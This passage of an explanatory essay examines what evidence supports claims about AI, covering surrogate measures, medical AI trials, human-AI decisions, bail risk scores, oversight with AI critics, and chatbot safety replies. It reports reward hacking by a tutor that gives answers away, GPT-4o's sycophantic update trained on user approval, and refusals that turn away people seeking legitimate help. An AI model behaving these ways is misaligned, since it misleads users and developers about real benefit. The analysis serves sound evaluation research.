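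The method depends on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that the experiment is a fair comparison, which randomisation ensures. Surrogacy is Prentice's demanding condition, applied to all the short-term measures together. Comparability means that the same short-term results lead to the same long-term outcomes in both sets of data. Comparability also requires the second set to include people with results like those in the experiment. The invented school also fails this requirement, because no unaided student scored 85 during practice.

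Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme with nine years of results. They hid the long-term results for Riverside, one of four sites, and predicted them from Riverside's short-term results and records from the other three sites. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to closely estimate the programme's actual effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, was 35% smaller than with the real long-term data, because the prediction leaves out much of the chance variation in people's later lives.

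With only the two sets of data, no test can show whether the three assumptions are all true. The researchers could run the Riverside check because they had the hidden results. They therefore recommend building a "library" of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. For AI, such a library would have to start with trials that measure both the surrogate and the long-term result.

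Using several surrogates makes the method safer because a treatment is less likely to change all of them without changing the outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertising. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them were more likely to buy. A clickbait advert gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so a prediction based on clicks alone would overestimate sales. Including the time people spend on the seller's website would correct much of the error.

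### More polyps, more tumours

Two uses of AI in medical imaging show what a well-chosen later measure can add. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel called polyps, and AI software marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and advanced adenomas are the most worrying.

Hersh's *More Evidence That We Need More Evidence for AI Interventions* summarises a review of trials in which doctors using AI found more adenomas, but not more advanced ones, and removed more harmless growths. A further trial looked directly for advanced growths, including cancers, and found them in 34.8% of patients examined with AI and 34.6% of those examined without it.

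Adenoma counts could still be a reasonable way to compare doctors. A doctor who finds more adenomas is probably examining the bowel more carefully, and so is less likely to miss something dangerous. Software that mostly finds additional small polyps raises the count without making the examination more careful in that sense. Removing small adenomas might prevent some cancers many years later, but these trials do not show whether it does.

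Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the MASAI breast screening trial, AI scored the risk, determined whether one or two radiologists would read the image, and marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University. Early results showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

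Extra detections are hard to interpret because some tumours found at screening would never have caused symptoms, and treating them does only harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. If AI finds dangerous tumours that radiologists would otherwise miss, there should be fewer interval cancers.

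*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among nearly 106,000 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to regard AI screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did. But the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the headline that AI "leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers" is stronger than the evidence.

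Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This is weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds, because finding more tumours raises sensitivity whether they are dangerous or harmless. The figures imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with AI and 5.0 without. Those extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%, even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000.

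In the MASAI trial, AI screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, with perhaps 0.2 fewer appearing later. Some of the other 1.2 may be tumours that the next screening round would have caught at a later stage, and finding those earlier would be a real gain. Longer follow-up can help to show whether this is the case. The MASAI result is much better evidence than a count of detections. Together with the saving in radiologists' time, it makes a good case for the system, but it does not yet show that fewer women die.

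Prentice used breast screening to show how hard it is to choose such a measure. For "advanced cancer" to replace deaths as the outcome in a screening trial, the definition has to be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying from the disease. It also has to be narrow enough that women inside it have the same risk whether or not screening found their cancer. A definition that meets one requirement may well fail the other.

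### Why training on a surrogate can break it

The risk of being misled by a surrogate is greater when developers train an AI model to raise it than it was in CAST, where nobody designed the drugs to exploit a weakness in the measure. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including methods that do nothing for the outcome.

This example uses a tutor that can reveal more or less of each answer. The figures below are invented and range from the unaided average in the earlier school example to the result with AI.

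| Share of each answer revealed | Average practice score | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 62.5 |
| 20% | 65 | 65.4 |
| 40% | 70 | 66.1 |
| 60% | 75 | 64.6 |
| 80% | 80 | 60.9 |
| 100% | 85 | 55.0 |

A little help from a tutor gets students past the point where they are stuck, so their practice and exam scores rise together. A developer who ran trials with tutors that revealed 0%, 20% and 40% of each solution would find practice scores a good surrogate for exam scores. If the developer then trained the tutor to maximise practice scores, it would end up revealing whole solutions, and exam scores would fall below those of students with no tutor. The trials were sound, but they covered only amounts of help at which both scores rise together.

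The same problem can arise without training. A company that builds fifty versions of a tutor and keeps the one with the highest practice score is also selecting for tutors that give answers away. Developers who train models on user ratings face this problem too.

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score without doing the job the score is meant to measure. One defence is to keep the outcome measure away from whatever is being optimised. For this reason, *StudentBench* (2026), which compares AI and human tutors for a graduate admissions test, gave the AI tutors no access to the final test and instructed them not to speculate about its contents. This stops a tutor from drilling students on the exact questions. It would be less effective if a developer repeatedly used the results to choose between tutors, because the final test would then become a target for optimisation too.

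Athey and colleagues make a similar point about "teaching to the test", and suggest using several tests. With enough optimisation, a model may score higher on all of them without improving the real outcome, so a developer still needs to measure that outcome from time to time.

### When the model changes

A surrogate is valid only for particular treatments, so an update to an AI model can make the surrogate invalid. Not every update needs a new outcome trial, though. Prentice allowed that evidence for one screening programme could extend to similar programmes. The need for a new trial depends on whether the update gives the system a new way to affect the surrogate or the outcome. Giving the same hints faster probably doesn't give a tutor a new way to affect either, but starting to finish students' calculations for them does, even if the developer describes the change as minor.

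Developers often update AI products during a study. Classes in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three, so the result is an average over two models. Google and Fab AI accepted this because ordinary classrooms would also switch to the latest version. In Tennessee, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo in January 2026 to open by default. After a change like that, more students might send a message simply because the window is open, and a count of messages would no longer measure the same thing as before.

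A better model does not necessarily lead to more learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, an analysis of many studies, detected no difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on learning, although the newer model did better on reasoning benchmarks. The studies may have been too few or too varied to reveal a modest difference.

*StudentBench* handles updates by adding new AI tutors to the experiment as they become available and randomly assigning students to them, so it measures learning separately for each tutor. It does not correct for testing many tutors separately, so a few could appear equivalent to human tutors by chance.

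A surrogate can also become unreliable even when nobody has changed the measure or the official tools. Universities have long treated coursework grades as a sign of what students know. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades* describes Igor Chirikov's study of 319 university courses, which links AI to a 13-percentage-point rise in the share of A grades. The increase came from homework grades, not exam scores. A university that wants to keep using homework as evidence of learning could compare homework grades each year with scores on a supervised exam covering the same material.

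## Claims that AI improves decisions

When a person uses AI to make a decision, researchers can measure the accuracy of the AI alone, the person alone, and the person using the AI. The claim that AI improves decisions means that people who use it make better decisions than people who don't. Developers often support this claim with the accuracy of the AI alone, which is only task evidence.

An AI's accuracy on a task can be a poor guide to how much it improves the decisions of people who use it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), an early trial, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, or with those sources alone. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of such trials. GPT-4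 on its own scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

In a second trial, published in 2025, Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on managing patients' care instead of diagnosing them. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 had barely helped with diagnosis in the first trial. Both trials used written cases rather than real patients, and GPT-4 is now long out of date.

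### Better than the person, or better than both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, in which people do better with AI than they do alone, from synergy, in which the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A court that must leave the decision to a judge can benefit from augmentation, while a company that could hand the whole task to the AI has more reason to ask for synergy.

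The 2024 review pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, does the same for generative AI and covers 420 papers. Both reviews express results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
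| People with AI, compared with the better of the person and the AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Two sets of studies with almost no overlap both showed this pattern.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 review included a measurement of the AI's performance alone. For the other 91%, nobody can tell whether people improved or worsened the AI's performance. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages poorly predict how any particular product will perform. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

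Whether combining a person with an AI improves decisions depends largely on which of them is better alone. In the 2024 review, combinations beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

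When a person working with an AI performs worse on average than the AI alone, that is not always a reason to remove the person. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, and a reviewer who makes many small errors may still catch the rare one that would do serious damage. The organisation also has to know in advance whether the person or the AI is better at the task, and it can't know this if it has measured only its staff or only the AI.

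### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each check the same 100 X-rays for a fracture. Over-reliance means the doctor accepts the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means the doctor rejects it when it is right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 20 | 10 |

The doctor alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 80. They disagree about 30 X-rays, and a doctor who always knew which of them to believe would get 90 right. Let a be the share of the AI's 20 useful corrections that the doctor accepts, and b the share of its 10 harmful ones. The number of right answers with the AI's help is

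60 + 20a + 10(1 − b)

If the doctor switches to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, a and b are both 0.4 and the total is 74. That is four more right answers than the doctor gets alone but six fewer than the AI gets alone, which is the usual pattern in the two reviews. The doctor loses 12 right answers by under-relying on the AI and four by over-relying on it.

Encouraging the doctor to trust the AI more helps only up to a point. If the doctor accepts useful and harmful corrections at the same rate, the total is 79 at 90% acceptance and cannot exceed 80. To beat the AI, the doctor has to tell good advice from bad. Accepting 90% of the useful corrections and 30% of the harmful ones would raise the total to 85.

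The results for the hotel reviews and the birds are consistent with this. On the reviews, people would score about 69% if they followed the AI in 78% of disagreements with no idea who was right. On the birds, people who followed the AI indiscriminately would have scored between 73% and 81%, however often they did so. They scored 90%, so they must have chosen well when to follow it.

Even skilled professionals may not make better decisions with AI. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made their readings more accurate, but the predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent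 evidence, although both came from the same image and could share the same mistake. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these habits, it would usually be better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have them work together.

Consistent with this, Vaccaro and colleagues found in the 2026 review that human-AI combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The studies compared may also have differed in other ways, so dividing tasks like this is a promising idea to test in an experiment, but not yet a rule for designing work.

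### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. The results are among the strongest task evidence for any medical AI. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the work, explains how the test runs.

Each of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system being evaluated then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A second AI model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only the findings that are requested. If the published case never mentioned a requested test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. A third model scores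 the diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a four or five counts as correct.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. In the 2025 version, the panel affected cost more than accuracy for the best model, OpenAI's o3. By itself, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, at an estimated $7,850 per case in visits and tests. With the panel, it diagnosed 79.9% correctly, at an estimated $2,397 per case.

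EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the newer figures. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases, compared with 22% for doctors working from memory and 36% for doctors using textbooks and online references. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

MAI-DxO's measured advantage depends heavily on which doctors it is compared with. It was nearly four times as accurate as doctors without references and 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with them. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) uses the more cautious comparison, "more than twice as accurate". Doctors at work can look things up and call a specialist about a puzzling patient, but the study did not include teams of specialists.

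This test is much closer to practice than an exam question because the system has to find the facts itself. But the Gatekeeper answers accurately and in clinical language, and real patients often don't. The main gap is that nobody measured how doctors use MAI-DxO. If a doctor accepted its answer only when it matched their own first guess, the 83% would be of little use to the patient. EconoTimes points out that the study also did not measure the quality of treatment or whether anyone's health improved.

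Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients, rather than the Gatekeeper, will talk to the system. Researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. Because the study would compare the AI alone with doctors alone, another trial would be needed to show that doctors decide better with MAI-DxO.

News reports can easily confuse these quantities. The press release for a different study in *Science*, which tested a language model on doctors' reasoning tasks, said the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model had suggested possible diagnoses as a second opinion, but had not made decisions in real time or managed any patients.

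### When only some results are visible

Benchmarks come with an answer key, but for many real decisions part of the key is missing. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. Doctors may never find out whether a patient they treated would have recovered anyway. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it makes it hard to test whether AI improves decisions, even with excellent records.

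In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding what to do with someone awaiting trial can release the person on a signed promise to return or demand cash bail. If the judge demands bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it.

Checking whether fewer of the people released without bail commit new offences is not a reliable test of a risk score. The invented figures below, per 1,000 cases, show why.

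| | No score | Score that helps the judge tell people apart | Score that mainly makes the judge harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, new offence | 150 | 130 | 115 |
| Released without bail, no new offence | 600 | 620 | 535 |
| Cash bail, so result hidden | 250 | 250 | 350 |
| Offence rate among those released without bail | 20.0% | 17.3% | 17.7% |
| Change in the number of wrong decisions | – | −40 | +30 |

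Both scores cut the offence rate by about the same amount, but one improves decisions and the other makes them worse. A wrong decision here means releasing someone without bail who then offends, or demanding bail from someone who would not have offended.

Needless bail is invisible in the records, so the last row seems impossible to calculate. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that randomisation makes it possible. If chance determines which cases come with a score, the two groups contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released. So if 20 more of these people turn up among those released, 20 fewer must be facing needless bail. This gives

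change in wrong decisions = change in (released, offended) − change in (released, did not offend)

The change is −20 − 20, or −40, for the helpful score and −35 + 65, or +30, for the harsh one. Researchers can calculate these changes without knowing how many people in either group faced bail needlessly.

The method is valid only if the score affects people solely through the judge's decision. This condition might not hold if judges told defendants their scores, since that could change the defendants' behaviour directly. The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case does not influence the judge's next decision. To make this more plausible, the researchers used only first arrests.

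*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presents data from its authors' own trial in Dane County, which it describes as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which is a simple formula rather than a modern AI model. It uses age and criminal history to rate the risks that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

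In an interim analysis of 1,891 cases, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 25% when the judge had. The advice therefore had some influence, but it did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions by any of the three measures of misconduct. The judge imposed cash bail in around a quarter of cases, both with and without the scores.

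The trial had no group in which the formula alone decided, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could not calculate its error rate exactly. When the formula would have released someone but the judge demanded bail, the result of releasing that person is unknown. The researchers calculated the best and worst results those cases could have produced. Across that range, the formula alone would have led to more needless bail than the judge did. A large language model they tried in the judge's place also did worse.

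Whether a score "improves" decisions also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The harsh score in the table prevents 35 offences but leaves 65 people facing needless bail. It is an improvement for anyone who thinks needless bail is less than about 54% as bad as a missed offence (35/65). In Dane County, the evidence on violent crime favoured the judge over the formula if needless bail was at least 35% as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit a violent crime. On missed court dates, it favoured the judge only if needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date.

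Even a perfectly accurate judge might not reduce crime by much, because the analysis counts bail as correct for anyone who would offend if released without it, including people who would pay bail and still offend. To find out whether the score made people safer, researchers would have to compare total offences between the two groups, including offences by people who faced bail.

### Do explanations and critiques help people catch errors?

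Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, hope that AI can help people supervise systems whose work is hard to check. A model might explain its answers, or a second model might critique them. The claim that this helps people catch errors is about how well people perform with the help, not about the quality of the explanation or critique on its own.

Researchers have often tested explanations with an easier task, in which people predict what the AI will decide. Buçinca and colleagues compared this kind of proxy task with real decisions in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). In their experiments, people judged the fat content of meals with an AI system's help. Results on the proxy task did not predict how well people decided with the AI, and neither did their trust in the system or their preference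 for one kind of explanation.

An explanation that makes the AI's reasoning easy to follow also helps people predict its answers, including the wrong ones. But to catch an error, a person has to notice that the reasoning is bad, and a fluent explanation can make that harder.

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations on performance, but in the 2026 meta-analysis people gained more from AI when its advice came with explanations. The difference could come from better explanations or from other features of the newer experiments. The larger gain also doesn't show that people caught more of the AI's errors. In the X-ray example, an explanation that raised the doctor's acceptance of all advice from 40% to 90% would improve the total from 74 to 79, but the doctor would also accept nine of the AI's ten harmful corrections instead of four. Claims that explanations help with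 oversight should therefore report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

AI critiques raise a similar problem when they increase false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain a serious bug. A reviewer alone catches four and wrongly flags five others. With an AI critic, the reviewer catches seven but wrongly flags 20, so only 26% of flags are correct, down from 44%. Catching three more bugs may be worth the extra false alarms in aircraft software but not on a website.

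In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI measured both the bugs reviewers caught and the nonexistent bugs they reported. Their AI critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Judged only by the number of bugs caught, the people would have seemed to contribute nothing.

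Oversight has its own selective labels problem. If a company investigates only the outputs that its reviewers flag, it never learns how many errors they missed. One solution is to plant known errors, as McAleese and colleagues did in part of their work, but the catch rate for planted errors is a fair guide to the rate for real ones only if the two are about equally hard to spot. Another is to check a random sample of unflagged outputs much more thoroughly, which takes more work but covers the errors that the model actually makes.

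### A heart-tracing alert and fewer deaths

A trial at two hospitals in Taiwan provides some of the best evidence that AI advice can help people. An AI system read patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and predicted who was at high risk of dying. The trial randomized whether a patient's doctor received the AI's report and warnings. It included 15,965 patients and 39 doctors, according to the review of clinical decision support that also covers the first GPT-4 trial. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or about one fewer death for every 143 patients.

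The cardiologist Eric Topol recently reviewed all 88 published randomised trials of medical AI, and none was designed mainly to test whether AI reduced deaths. Most measured intermediate results, such as the number of polyps found. Researchers can count deaths without a panel of experts to interpret them. They can also count deaths in both groups whatever the doctors decided, so the selective labels problem does not arise.

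Almost all the benefit was among patients whose ECGs the system had classed as high risk. Their death rate was 31% lower with the alerts (95% interval 10% to 47%). This pattern would be expected if the alerts caused the benefit, since doctors had little reason to treat the other patients differently.

It is less clear how the alerts saved lives. Topol notes that they typically led to a transfer to intensive care and made doctors more aware of the danger, and that the high-risk patients died of many different causes. Among these patients, deaths from heart problems fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. That drop accounts for less than a third of the seven lives saved per 100 that Topol reports. The alerts may have worked mainly by showing busy doctors which patients to look at again. If so, the trial is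 stronger evidence that the alerts save lives than that doctors made more accurate diagnoses.

Some caution is warranted because several of the researchers declared a financial interest in the system and the same doctors treated patients in both groups. If an alert led to one patient getting an intensive care bed that would otherwise have gone to a control patient, the trial would overestimate the benefit of giving alerts for all patients. If doctors became more watchful with all their patients, the trial would underestimate that benefit.

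Similar technology has not always had this effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a randomised trial of AI that reads ECGs for signs of a weakly pumping heart. In the AI group, 4.3% of patients died, compared with 4.5% of the control group. The hazard ratio (the ratio of death rates over time) was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.17. Doctors usually follow up such a finding with an ultrasound scan of the heart, but 17.1% of the AI group had one, compared with 17.3% of the control group. The AI's findings apparently did not lead doctors to order more scans, so patients had little chance to benefit.

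In a third trial, with 43,234 patients, AI alerts did change how doctors acted. For emergency patients with a severe type of heart attack, the median time from arrival to reopening the blocked artery fell from 96 minutes to 82. Treatment time is a process measure, but it is much more closely tied to survival than the accuracy of the ECG reading is.

The Taiwanese mortality trial compared the alerts with ordinary care, so a hospital that already has a good warning system, such as one based on pulse and blood pressure, might gain less from adding the alerts.

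## Claims that an AI system protects or benefits its users

In the Taiwanese trial, a doctor acted as an intermediary between the AI system and the patient, but someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may have no intermediary. Developers now publish figures on how their models handle such conversations and often describe them in terms of safety and support, although they have usually measured the model's replies.

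### Replies to users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is unusually clear that the company counted replies that fell short of its own guides. The guides describe good and bad replies to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI, for instance by writing ideal replies and rating real ones. OpenAI then updated GPT-5 and estimated how much less often its replies fell short.

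| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in replies that did not fully comply with the guides, in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies to difficult conversations, compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliant replies in difficult test conversations, scored automatically: new GPT-5 and previous GPT-5 | 92% and 27% | 91% and 77% | 97% and 50% |
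| Share of weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

The rows differ partly because the clinicians compared the update with an older model. Clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on which replies were desirable. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in how it detects them can shift the figures considerably. Even so, all three kinds of measurement show improvement, which is good evidence that the model's replies moved closer to what clinicians wanted.

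The percentage drop in replies that fall short of a guide does not measure how much danger an update removed, because some faults are much worse than others. One reply might leave out a helpline number, while another encourages someone to hurt themselves. Suppose 1,000 replies fall short, 950 with minor faults and 50 that are dangerous. An update that removes 650 of the minor faults and none of the dangerous replies achieves a 65% reduction. Another update could remove only the 50 dangerous replies, a 5% reduction, and do far more good.

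To support the claim that the update "reduces harm", OpenAI would need to measure its effect on people. For example, it could test whether, among adults whose messages show explicit signs of suicidal planning, replacing August's GPT-5 with October's reduces the number per 1,000 who need hospital treatment for self-harm within 90 days. OpenAI would have to find out what happened to users after they closed the app and estimate what would have happened with the old model. The study would have to be very large because such events are rare. Calls to a helpline would be easier to count, but OpenAI would then need evidence that the extra calls prevent injuries.

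Judging replies without information about the user can also make them look safer than they are. In *Safe for Whom?*, an AI judge without this information rated health and financial advice from three leading models as safe, 5 out of 7. When given a profile of a highly vulnerable user, with problems such as heavy debt, illness and isolation, it rated the same advice 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Adding details about the user to the question did not close the gap. The exact scores depend on the judge and its instructions, but the drop matters for a company whose most worrying cases involve its most vulnerable users.

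OpenAI described later results more narrowly, in wording that matches what it measured. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) states that its tests measured how often the model gave "the intended safe response" in simulated high-risk conversations. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, this rate improved by 50%. Without the starting rate, readers cannot tell whether it rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of bad replies.

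### What a refused user does next

Testers can count refusals without tracking what users do afterward, but whether a refusal protects the user depends on what the user does next. Some people drop the idea, while others reword the request or ask another chatbot. A refusal may also leave people without the help they wanted because their wording resembled a dangerous request.

Suppose a new model refuses 95% of requests for dangerous crash diets, up from 75%. That is 200 more refusals per 1,000 requests. If four in five of those users find a crash diet elsewhere, the change keeps 40 people from getting one. If the new model also turns away 100 people who wanted help recovering from an eating disorder, users as a whole may be no safer, despite the higher refusal rate.

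Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, devised a way to use existing chat logs to measure one effect of refusals, which is whether users re-engage. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer another that is almost identical. This chance variation works much like random assignment in a trial. Kireyev applied the method to 15 models. For about half of those with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to re-engage. The rest showed no distinguishable effect, though one of them had a positive estimate, apparently because persistent users retried the refused request.

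The method costs only about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations and does not require a company to refuse people for the sake of an experiment, but it assumes that small differences in wording are unrelated to how determined the user is. The larger limitation is that re-engagement can be good or bad for the user. Someone who leaves may have given up a dangerous plan or taken it to another service, and the logs do not record which.

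In interviews reported in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), some users who had sought mental health support from a chatbot came to accept its refusals, while others abandoned it, and one "opted for Gemini" after ChatGPT refused. Interviews like these cannot show how common each response is.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can harm a distressed user, who may experience it as rejection and be left without support. This is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and does not measure users' health. The user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance, in which the model helps with part of a request. But people may dislike a refusal that protects them, so their reactions do not show whether refusals harm them.

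*Risk and Refusal* (2026) separates refusing to give harmful assistance from refusing to engage with a person who seeks help. People who mention self-harm are typically expressing distress rather than asking for dangerous information, and suicide prevention relies on staying in contact with them. A benchmark that counts every refusal as safe would reward a model for ending these conversations. Developers can fix the benchmark without an outcome study by scoring the two kinds of refusal separately, but they would still have to find out whether people who stay in the conversation are more likely to get help.

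### Flattery that users prefer

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well on the company's standard evaluations before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of other users, and those who got it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release tracked sycophancy.

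An A/B test can be a sound randomised trial, but this one measured users' ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery can raise without benefiting users. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. Training had made the problem worse because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly training the model to win the approval it then used to judge the result.

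After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Those tests can support the claim that a model flatters people less. A developer also needs evidence of how flattery affects users to claim that reducing it protects them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides both task and outcome evidence. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. In 51% of cases, the models said the writer was not in the wrong.

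Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

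These are effects on people, measured against a comparator, but the researchers recorded what participants intended to do rather than whether they apologised. In the other experiment, which used written conflicts, the comparator was a reply that agreed with the human consensus that the person was in the wrong, so the difference combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by adding a neutral model that neither agreed nor disagreed. The study randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Over three weeks, those given a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, chosen because uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

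During that time, people who used the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. They were also almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the model as to friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, felt about as well understood by the people in their lives, and were no less intellectually humble. Emotional well-being did not differ between users of the three kinds of AI.

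The harm in this trial was therefore small and limited to a few of the outcomes that Ibrahim and colleagues measured. They had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. They point out that small effects could add up across hundreds of millions of users, and three weeks is too short to know whether the effect grows or fades. For now, a developer that cuts flattery in half has better grounds for claiming that reduction than for promising that its users' lives will improve.

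Letting users choose would not solve the problem. In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

### The AI Security Institute's advice trial

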